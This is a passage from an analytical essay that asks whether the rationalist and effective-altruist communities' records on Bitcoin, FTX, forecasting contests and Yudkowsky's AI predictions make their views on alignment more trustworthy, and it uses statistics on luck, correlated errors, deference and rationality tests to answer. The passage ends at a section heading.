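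LessWrong users had an unusual chance to get rich from Bitcoin. Its anonymous inventor contacted Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, before almost anyone else. Another contributor, Hal Finney, was the first person besides the inventor to make a transaction. As Alexander recounts in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, a post called "Making Money With Bitcoin" appeared on the forum in early 2011, when one bitcoin cost 91 cents. The writer Gwern predicted that a bitcoin could someday be worth more than $10,000, and the price had passed that level by the end of 2017.

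Alexander used a survey of his blog's readers to find out how many people had acted on this. By December 2017, 15% of the readers who had come from LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, compared with 9% of all his readers. About 3% of the LessWrong group had made over $100,000. An investment of $10 in 2011 would have been enough to make that much. He gave the community a C and himself an F, because he had agreed with the posts and looked up how to buy bitcoins but decided it was too much work.

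Readers of the same blog are a better comparison group than the general public, but they may not be similar enough to LessWrong members. LessWrong attracted libertarian programmers, who were the people most likely to try Bitcoin anyway. We could credit members' reasoning only if they had done better than readers of other libertarian or Silicon Valley blogs. People also haven't agreed on what share of members should have made money, so the grade of C is little more than Alexander's impression.

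Early advocates recommended buying bitcoins because the possible gain was very large, so their advice was also not quite a forecast. When Alexander wrote, ten bitcoins that had cost about $10 were worth $116,000, so buying them had been a good gamble for anyone who put the chance of such a rise above roughly 1 in 11,600. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 was right to buy, but their forecast would have a Brier score of 0.998, almost the worst possible. Gwern also thought Bitcoin would reach $10,000 only by becoming the world's currency, which is not what happened.

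Another reply to Alexander was that his lesson would have been expensive to follow. Investors hear about many opportunities that supposedly offer a 5,000-fold gain, and someone who could be talked into Bitcoin could also have been talked into the others. To judge the method, we would need to know all the investments people recommended by using it, including those that came to nothing.

Alexander notes that people in the community use a similar argument about superintelligent AI, because they think the far future is so important that even a small chance of affecting it is worth pursuing. Such an argument worked for Bitcoin, but that isn't evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

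### FTX

Critics, in turn, cite the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who had promised to give away most of his wealth. In 2022 he launched the Future Fund, which employed effective altruists to give money to projects intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX collapsed that November, when it emerged that billions of dollars of its customers' money were missing, and the fund collapsed with it.

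Tyler Cowen drew his lesson the same month in *A simple point about existential risk*. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Cowen observed that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they "were as close to it as one could possibly be". He therefore doubted that they could predict such risks for far more complex and distant systems. He also thought that many real dangers come from hubris and human frailty, and preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions.

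Several effective altruists replied that Cowen was using "existential risk" in two senses. One asked readers to imagine a stranger who warns of an epidemic of "pigeon flu" next month, with arguments too technical to follow. If the stranger had made terrible forecasts about swine flu, Ebola and Covid-19, that would be an excellent reason to ignore the warning. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would be a weaker reason, and being bad at video games would be weaker still. On this view, a failure counts for more the closer its subject is to the question at hand. Missing the danger at FTX, like the mistakes in statistics, is embarrassing and reflects on the people's competence, but it isn't a failed forecast of human extinction.

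Others argued by analogy that if a hurricane injured a group of climatologists who hadn't predicted it, most people would still trust their models of the climate in 2200. A critic answered that a better comparison would be a climate organisation that built its headquarters on a flood plain and didn't buy insurance. The Future Fund's staff claimed to be good at thinking about risk, and losing their money set back the work they thought most important.

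Some defenders also said that nobody had made a bad forecast, because nobody had considered the question. The Future Fund had held an open competition for project ideas, and as far as one defender knew, no entrant had proposed investigating FTX. This is only partly reassuring, because people who want to protect humanity from unprecedented dangers have to notice questions that others aren't asking, and they overlooked an obvious one about their own main donor. A three-year-old cryptocurrency company was never a safe source of billions of dollars. One commenter thought the leaders' fault would be minor if they had considered a collapse and judged it too unlikely, but serious if they had never thought of it.

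Cowen's argument also needs a comparison group. Professional investors put large sums into FTX and missed the fraud too, so effective altruists may have done no worse than others who dealt with the company. But some effective altruists had known Bankman-Fried for years.

FTX is a worrying precedent for anyone who relies on effective altruists to judge whether the head of an AI company will keep promises about safety, since that may again mean assessing a persuasive person who shares their aims. It has little bearing on how well they judge whether a model in training would hide its goals.

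### Calibration and forecasting contests

Scoring many members' answers avoids some of the problems with judging a community by famous cases. LessWrong's surveys have sometimes tested calibration. In one survey from the 2010s, users answered ten trivia questions, such as which planet is the densest, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

Judging calibration one question at a time is misleading, because if a plausible guess happens to be wrong, everyone who made it will look overconfident on that question, however well calibrated they are in general. The survey's organiser judged the results this way and thought they were terrible. On the hardest question, about the bestselling video game, people who were 50% sure of their answer were right only 13% of the time.

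Another member therefore combined all ten questions for 1,141 respondents. They were mildly overconfident, expecting to get 4.79 answers right on average and getting 4.40. People who had attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the community and teaches reasoning skills, overestimated their scores by only 0.15 answers. So did people with very high scores on IQ or college admission tests, whether or not they had attended. The workshops may have helped, or they may have attracted people who were already good at judging their own accuracy.

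Across the whole sample, people with closer ties to the community were less overconfident, but the correlation was only 0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence. The results suggest that LessWrong users are fairly well calibrated about trivia, but because no outsiders answered the same questions, we can't tell whether they are better calibrated than other educated people who like quizzes.

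At the start of 2022, Alexander and two colleagues ran a forecasting contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 possible events, such as a Russian invasion of Ukraine, after at most five minutes of research per question. Alexander (2023) reported in *Who predicted 2022* that LessWrong users "didn't significantly outperform others, which disappointed me". The median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants.

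This is the nearest thing to a fair test of the community, because the entrants committed themselves in advance and the organisers scored everyone in the same way, including people who did badly. It is also closer to the kind of evidence Karnofsky found lacking in 2012, when he looked for signs that the Singularity Institute's supporters were unusually rational. But the comparison group was demanding. The other entrants mostly read Alexander's blog, so they were probably well educated and interested in forecasting, and many had presumably picked up the same ideas as LessWrong users. The contest suggests that using the forum makes little difference among people who would enter such a contest anyway, but it doesn't show that LessWrong users forecast no better than the general public. Alexander didn't publish the size of the difference, so a small advantage is possible.

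Individuals varied much more. Peter Wildeford, co-head of the effective altruist research organisation Rethink Priorities, came 20th, while Alexander beat only 54% of the field. Future Perfect, an effective altruism-inspired section of the news site Vox, had published forecasts for some of the questions. Alexander roughly calculated that these would have put it in the 17th percentile.

About 3,300 people entered the next contest. According to Alexander's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Wildeford did very well again, coming 65th among people who couldn't see each other's forecasts. Five of the previous year's top 15 also returned, and on average they reached the 88th percentile. Alexander attributes their consistency to skill and their original places at the top partly to luck. His own score rose from the 54th percentile to the 88th, so a single year's result is a noisy measure. He gave no separate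 figures for LessWrong users. A person's scores over several years are a better guide to their forecasting ability than which forum they use.

### Predictions about technology and AI

Yudkowsky has probably done as much as anyone to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction, so his predictions matter more here than a typical forum user's. By 2022, he was saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. That year, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined some of Yudkowsky's predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky any more than to other smart people who have thought about AI risk for a long time.

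Two of the predictions clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute was designing a new programming language for the project and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

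Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite its own code. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. AI progress since then has required enormous amounts of both, though Hanson hadn't foreseen modern machine learning either.

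Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in his own arguments. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, when in Garfinkel's view the case still had important gaps. Later Yudkowsky relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which are attempts to predict advanced AI's behavior from a theorem about rational choice. Garfinkel agrees with critics who say the theorem implies little or nothing about that behavior. This example counts against Yudkowsky only if those critics are right.

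Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a complete review would make a better impression. He hadn't fully read some of the work he was describing, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something. His list is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky has sometimes been dramatically overconfident, but it doesn't show how often.

It may be unfair to judge a person in their forties by what they wrote at 20, especially since Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel accepted that this might apply to the nanotechnology example, but he kept it because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current view. Both were confident and unusual predictions that a new technology would soon kill everyone. He added that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly discussed how long he had taken to see that alignment was important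 and difficult, and didn't discuss his overconfidence about dates.

The record also includes successes. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were arguing about how abruptly AI would improve, and looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

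Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. By Goldman's method, someone who had thought their outlooks equally credible should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky's. If no AI had succeeded, the same person should have moved only to about 52% for Christiano's, because both men had expected failure. Neither forecast was good in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's 16% scored 0.71 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and Christiano's 8% scored 0.85. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The bet is evidence about which of the two to trust on the pace of AI, but one question is a poor test even of that. Larger tournaments on AI progress are better tests.

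Dylan Matthews makes a broader case for the community. In 2015, he was taken aback by how much people at an effective altruism conference talked about AI. He wrote an article for Vox worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract a movement that could do so much for poor people and animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called his mistake "extremely, extremely obvious". The people he had met at the conference included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of its Claude models. Matthews now has much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers in 2015.

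Matthews's comparison group is computer scientists, banks and insurers. In 2015 he assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. They weren't, and he now thinks those institutions were either worse at prediction than he had believed or less interested in it. His 2015 article is itself part of the sceptics' record.

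He also says that Wildeford and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and that their main mistake was to underestimate AI companies' revenue. He says that most of the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have turned out right too. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews expects the real figure to be $650 billion to $700 billion, which is 25% to 35% more, even though many people had thought Aschenbrenner's expectations were too dramatic.

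These forecasts are better evidence than stories about Covid-19 because they have dates and numbers. But Matthews chose them as examples of success, and the people he remembers from the conference are ones who became influential. He says they shared an openness to the idea that AI could be hugely important. This is less than a forecast, and their views on the dangers differed then and still do. Some of them also helped to build the technology, so its success was partly their own doing. Matthews now works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, which has made AI risk a priority. He mentions a counterexample, the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation often went badly wrong. His own attitude has changed only partly, since he would have dismissed a prediction of 30% annual economic growth outright in 2015 and is now extremely sceptical of it.

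Predicting that AI will be powerful is different from predicting that it will be dangerous. Companies would have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI whether or not advanced systems tend to develop unintended goals, so Aschenbrenner's successful forecast of that investment is only weak evidence about whether they do. The forecast does support his judgment about how quickly the industry will grow, and people who expect the danger to arrive soon depend on that judgment.

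### Which cases are unrelated to alignment

The record on questions unrelated to alignment covers Covid-19, Bitcoin, FTX, the trivia questions and the contests, which were mainly about politics and economics. In the best-measured part of this record, LessWrong users showed no clear advantage over similar people. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was also about a different subject, but one closer to alignment, because he was again reasoning about how a future technology might destroy humanity.

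The Olympiad bet, the prediction that a small team would build a superhuman AI, and the forecasts that Matthews cites are all about AI itself. An outsider can reasonably give them more weight than anything about epidemics, but that means relying on a record in AI, with no need to infer from unrelated subjects. Most of these predictions are about how fast AI will advance and how much companies will spend on it. Of all the examples, only Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk are directly about how misaligned systems would behave, and people who have studied them still disagree about how well they have held up.

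## Luck, selection and shared error

The second premise is that a community that has beaten a fair comparison group did so through skill, and that the people and methods behind its record also produced its views on alignment. Simple statistics show how luck can produce a good record, and how little evidence a community's agreement may add even when its members are skilled.

### Lucky records

If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. About one will have a perfect record, and about ten more will get nine right. On the next ten questions, the person with the perfect record will probably get about five right, like everyone else. A perfect score is therefore much less impressive from someone we noticed because of it than from someone we had decided to watch beforehand.

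Choosing which predictions to remember also distorts a track record. A blogger who makes 100 predictions by flipping a coin will get about 50 right. An admirer can then truthfully list ten successes, and a critic ten failures.

People find such lists persuasive even when they know how the examples were chosen. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company. Some participants first saw five successful companies listed with founders who had graduated. Others saw the same companies listed with founders who had dropped out, since companies such as Spotify have both. Participants had to acknowledge that there were plenty of examples on the other side, but those who saw dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a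 dropout than those who saw graduates.

Correct predictions of disasters are especially memorable, but they can be a poor guide to skill. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added a large fixed amount to each of those forecasts. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 compared with 0.64). But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller (1.16 compared with 1.35), so anyone who judged the two only by extreme events would have chosen the worse forecaster.

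Real forecasters show a similar pattern. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of bad judgment. Because such events are rare, people who overreact to a few signals predict them more often than people who weigh all the evidence. Denrell and Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters with big wins against the consensus were the worst over the long term.

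We therefore can't learn much from a community's early warning about Covid-19 unless we know how often it had warned about outbreaks that came to nothing. People who dismiss every alarm can also have a good record without knowing anything about epidemics. If one alarm in twenty is real, they will be right 95% of the time.

### How far to trust a good record elsewhere

Scoring people on many questions reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the questions into two sets and correlating people's scores on the two sets. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports an estimate of 0.74 for 515 people in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the original superforecasters. In two seasons of a later tournament,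 the estimates were 0.36 and 0.54.

We can use reliability to estimate how skilled a person with a good record is likely to be in a new subject. We measure the person's standing in standard deviations above the comparison group's average. If two quantities are correlated, a person's expected standing on one is usually their standing on the other multiplied by the correlation. We apply this rule twice, first to estimate the person's true skill in the old subject from their record, and then to estimate their skill in the new subject from their skill in the old one.

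The correlation between scores and true skill is the square root of the reliability. This is because two sets of scores in the same subject are related only through the skill that both reflect. Their correlation, which is the reliability, is therefore the correlation between scores and skill multiplied by itself. If r is the correlation between true skill in the two subjects, then

expected standing in the new subject = r × √reliability × observed standing.

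Suppose someone's record in one subject is 2 standard deviations above average, which puts them in roughly the top 2%. If the record's reliability is 0.64, their true skill is probably about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between skill in that subject and skill in a new one is 0.3, their expected skill in the new subject is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations above average. Assuming skill follows a bell curve, this person has a 91% chance of being more skilled than a random member of the comparison group in the old subject, but only a 63% chance in the new one.

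The next table gives the expected standing of the same person for other values of r and reliability.

| r | Reliability 0.36 | Reliability 0.64 | Reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

When r is 0.3, removing all the luck from the record raises the estimate only from 0.48 to 0.60, whereas doubling r doubles the estimate. So if r is low, we will learn little about a community's skill at alignment by scoring it on another thousand questions about elections. The formula also works for bad records, so someone 2 standard deviations below average has an expected standing of −0.48.

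These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody has measured r between election forecasting and alignment judgment, and nobody can for claims about machines that don't exist yet. The nearest figures that Atanasov and Himmelstein report come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, in which accuracy inside and outside their specialities correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Luck affects both sets of scores, so the correlation between true skills was probably higher, but alignment is much further from politics than one political speciality is from another.

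A correlation across individuals also may not hold across communities. Within every community, the best election forecasters might be the best judges of safety methods. Yet the community that forecasts elections best on average might have the worst views on alignment, perhaps because a persuasive but mistaken essay convinced nearly everyone in it. Comparing members of that community wouldn't reveal the mistake, because nearly all of them share it.

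### When a thousand people count as three

Averaging many people's judgments tends to cancel out their independent errors, but not the errors they share. Agreement among a thousand skilled people may therefore be weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

We can calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation c. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. If the judges were independent, it would be v/n. The number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise is therefore

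effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With 1,000 judges and a correlation c of 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Ten of those judges would already give an effective number of 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. The effective number can't exceed 1/c, which is 3.33 here, however many people join.

Measured correlations are sometimes higher than that. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If their errors were also correlated at 0.6, averaging the forecasts of any number of managers would be no more accurate than averaging 1.7 independent forecasts.

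People can make the same mistakes without talking to one another. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information. AI models are an unusually clear example because researchers can check thousands of their answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators on similar tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, assuming the annotators were interchangeable.

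Accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each of which was right more than 90% of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Communities of people may not behave the same way, but a community's general intelligence doesn't guarantee that its members make different mistakes.

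The effective number describes how precise an average is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority will be right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* includes a model in which everyone copies a single opinion on some questions and judges independently on the rest. Suppose each of 1,000 people is right 70% of the time and they all copy on 30% of questions. When they judge independently, about 700 are right, so the majority is almost never wrong. When they copy, they are all right 70% of the time and all wrong the rest. Overall, the majority is right on about 91% of questions, compared with 78% for a majority of three independent judges.

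In this model, a vote of 700 to 300 is excellent evidence, while a unanimous vote is no better than one person's opinion. Real communities don't fit the model this neatly, but outsiders often find agreement reassuring without asking where it came from. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports experiments in which people who relied on advisers were more confident when the advisers agreed, but their confidence didn't depend on how closely related the advisers' information was.

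The correlation between members' errors can also vary by subject. Before an election, a forum's 1,000 members may read different newspapers, live in different places and support different parties. If the correlation between their errors is 0.05, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of 20 independent judges. On alignment they may have read the same few authors, and if the correlation is 0.6, their average is less accurate than that of two independent judges. The community's election forecast would be good partly because it combines many separate opinions, and most of that benefit would disappear on alignment. The second premise can therefore fail even if every member is equally skilled at both subjects.

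### Whose opinions are they?

There is a little evidence about whom members of these communities listen to. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon extremely capable AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* reports whom they said they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone below these four, or more.

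Even these few people weren't independent of one another. The survey's organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One commenter suspected that some of the less popular people also deferred to the most popular ones, in which case the survey understated how much people deferred.

Metaculus, a website that combines and scores many users' forecasts, was among the less common answers. Respondents more often named individuals who had written at length about AI. That may have been sensible, but a good average score on Metaculus would then be weak evidence about the quality of the opinions these respondents were adopting. Likewise, Peter Wildeford's results in forecasting contests are evidence about the community's view of alignment only to the extent that the community listens to him or reasons as he does.

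The survey has obvious weaknesses. Its respondents chose to take part, and it asked about timelines rather than how misaligned systems would behave. It is also hard to say how carefully someone must study an argument before the conclusion counts as their own. Another commenter thought people might have been keen to claim an independent view because the community admires independent thinking.

Deference can make a community much more confident than its evidence justifies. Suppose one person finds evidence that doubles the odds that a danger is real, and nine friends adopt the belief out of trust, without learning anything new. A newcomer who starts at 50% then meets all ten and mistakes them for independent witnesses, each with evidence of the same strength. Ten doublings raise the newcomer's odds to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9% confidence. If others then defer to the newcomer, the result is a deference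 cascade. Garfinkel worried about such cascades, particularly for new members, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

Nobody in this story is dishonest, and the newcomer could avoid the mistake by asking where the others got their belief. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that launched the survey, encourages people to volunteer this information, for example by saying that they are just using Cotra's estimate. If people don't share their sources, discussion may produce agreement without improving accuracy. As *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) recounts, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. Becker and colleagues later found that the effect depends on the network of who influences whom.

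A community can also become nearly unanimous without anyone deferring to others. Suppose 2,000 thoughtful people hear the argument that AI might cause human extinction, and half of them find it convincing. Of those convinced, 30% join a forum to discuss it, compared with 3% of the others. The forum will have 300 members who accept the argument and 30 who don't, so 91% of its members will accept an argument that convinced only half of the original group.

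Organisations select people in this way too. As Garfinkel understands it, the institute that became MIRI was founded largely because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity unless someone built a superhuman AI first. Anyone who joined at that time probably already had unusual opinions about AI. No survey seems to have measured how much of the agreement in these communities comes from such selection. Few people join a rationalist forum because of who they think will win the next election, so a community's election forecasts could be free of the bias that affects its views on AI.

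Members also have different incentives when they think about AI. A forecaster who changes their mind about an election during a tournament loses nothing, and will score better if the new opinion is right. Someone who works for an AI safety charity and met most of their friends there could lose a great deal by deciding that the danger is imaginary. Events would probably take years to prove them right, if they ever did. A good tournament record shows how well someone judges when accuracy is rewarded, and they may judge less well when agreement is rewarded instead.

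### Agreement that comes from evidence

Members may agree because they have seen the same evidence and understood it correctly. Two accountants who add up the same column of figures will usually reach the same total without copying each other. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled agreement between judges and found that it depends in large part on how closely related the judges' pieces of information are. If most of the available evidence points the same way, so will most people's opinions, even if they never meet.

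Agreement doesn't prove groupthink, because people may agree because they are right. The c in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, and people who are right have no errors to share. With elections, we can wait for the result and see whether members tend to be wrong together. Many questions about alignment have no result to check, so we can't measure c and can only look at how people came to hold their beliefs.

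Sharing evidence doesn't create more of it, and if the evidence is misleading, it will mislead everyone who relies on it. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones.

An outsider can still give some extra weight to the agreement of readers who checked an argument. Suppose a famous author's opinion has raised the outsider's confidence in a conclusion from 50% to 67%. A careful reader would accept the author's argument 80% of the time if the conclusion were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That reader's agreement should raise the outsider's confidence to 73%, and agreement from ten such readers, checking independently, would raise it to 97%. If the readers instead accepted whatever the author wrote, their agreement would leave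 the outsider at 67%.

There is some evidence that people in these communities check arguments for themselves. When Yudkowsky relied on coherence arguments, the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo both objected, and Garfinkel's impression is that people no longer use those arguments very often. He also says most researchers now give less weight to the sudden AI takeover that early writing emphasised. A community that only repeated its founders' opinions would have been less likely to change this way. But these are one person's impressions, and we can't tell from them what share of members check the arguments.

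### The same tests for sceptics

Communities that doubt the danger can have the same problems. Machine learning researchers learn from similar textbooks, attend the same conferences and admire many of the same people, so they may well share errors too. No equivalent of the deference survey shows whose opinions sceptical researchers rely on today.

Selection can also make a sceptical group look more united than it was. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a department come to think that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. If 30 of them leave to work on safety and everyone else stays, the share of sceptics in the department rises from 60% to 86%. Those who stay in the industry may also have salaries and shares that depend on AI companies being allowed to continue.

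An outsider who has already heard from a large community should therefore look elsewhere for further opinions. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, consulting 1,100 members instead of 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a thousandth of an independent judge. One equally good judge whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a whole one. That judge might be useful even if less knowledgeable, since *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites earlier work showing that independent panels can outperform more expert panels whose members share their errors. A donor who has spent a year talking to rationalists would probably learn more from a few machine learning researchers who have studied the arguments and never used LessWrong. A legislator who has heard only from machine learning professors would benefit from consulting a few people who have spent years on alignment.

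## Is rational thinking one general trait?

The third premise of the argument from an outside record is that skill carries over to distant subjects. This would be easy to defend if rationality were one general trait that some people have more of, because being right about an epidemic would then be evidence of an ability that also helps with AI. Superforecasters do better than ordinary forecasters on several laboratory reasoning tests, which fits this idea. Psychologists have tested it more directly by giving the same people many kinds of reasoning problems and checking whether those who do well on one kind also do well on the others.

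### Two sets of tests

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) in 2016. Its 20 subtests cover topics including probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence, financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracy theories. One subtest uses puzzles like this: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

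Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But if she is, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Either way the answer is yes. The puzzle requires no special knowledge, only the effort of working through both possibilities. Other subtests depend on what Stanovich calls "mindware", meaning rules and knowledge a person has to learn, such as how to combine probabilities.

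The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC), which Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff introduced in 2007, is shorter and has six tasks. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) gives an example from the sunk-cost task. You have paid $100 towards a $200 gold ring when a new shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. You can't get your $100 back, but switching would still save you $10. People who keep paying the first shop are letting money they can't recover influence their decision.

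Scores on these artificial problems are somewhat related to real-life outcomes. Adults with higher A-DMC scores report fewer bad outcomes, such as bankruptcy, and Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that this held after controlling for intelligence and social background. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence*, an entry in an archive of psychological tests, gives a correlation of 0.29 with better outcomes, so the scores account for about 8% of the variation. The relationship may be weaker among professionals, who resemble the communities in the AI debate more than the general public does. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress* cites a study of two professional groups in which A-DMC scores did not help explain such outcomes.

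The scores are also fairly stable over time. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores of 146 people who took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version at 30. Their overall scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability. Stability varied widely between the individual tasks.

| Task | What it measures | Reliability at 30 | Correlation between 19 and 30 |
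|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Choosing the product that fits a stated rule | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Recognising social norms | Estimating how many peers would excuse bad behaviour | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money that is already lost | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Resistance to framing | Giving the same answer when only the wording changes | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together | 0.65 | 0.07 |
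| Under/overconfidence | Matching confidence to knowledge | 0.80 | −0.03 |

The last row is evidence against calibration being a general trait. Teenagers whose confidence matched their knowledge were no more likely than others to be well calibrated at 30. Both versions of the task were fairly reliable, so noise isn't a good explanation. But the eleven-year gap or the change in questions could also explain the result. The teenagers answered questions about drugs, sexual health and general knowledge, while many of the adult questions came from advice books on subjects such as money and health.

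### What a general factor is

In the early 1900s, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, which he called *g*, affected their performance in every subject. Psychologists call such a quantity a general factor.

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor explains. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Rational thinking would be one trait in this sense if very different kinds of tests all had high loadings on a single factor.

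Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, looked for such a factor in 331 people aged 18 to 35. One test covered the conjunction fallacy, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Another tested whether people ignore base rates. For example, participants learned that a group contained 996 women and 4 men, read a stereotypically male description of a random member, and said which sex that person was more likely to be. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test whether a rule is false.

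The factor had loadings of 0.86 on the conjunction test, 0.57 on the base-rate test and 0.33 on the card test, so it explained 74%, 33% and 11% of the variation in their scores. Multiplying the first two loadings gives 0.49, which is the correlation Burgoyne and colleagues observed between those two tests.

The match is weak evidence for the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The researchers also acknowledge that the factor mainly reflects the two tests about probability. They had left out a fourth test because people who did better on the others did worse on it. One of its questions was how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after testing positive, if 1% of people have the disease and the medical test is 99.5% accurate. The right answer is 67%.

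Three intelligence tests in the same study, using shapes, numbers and letters, correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.66. The four rationality tests correlated at only 0.24 on average, ignoring the fact that the fourth correlated with the others in the wrong direction.

### The search for a single factor

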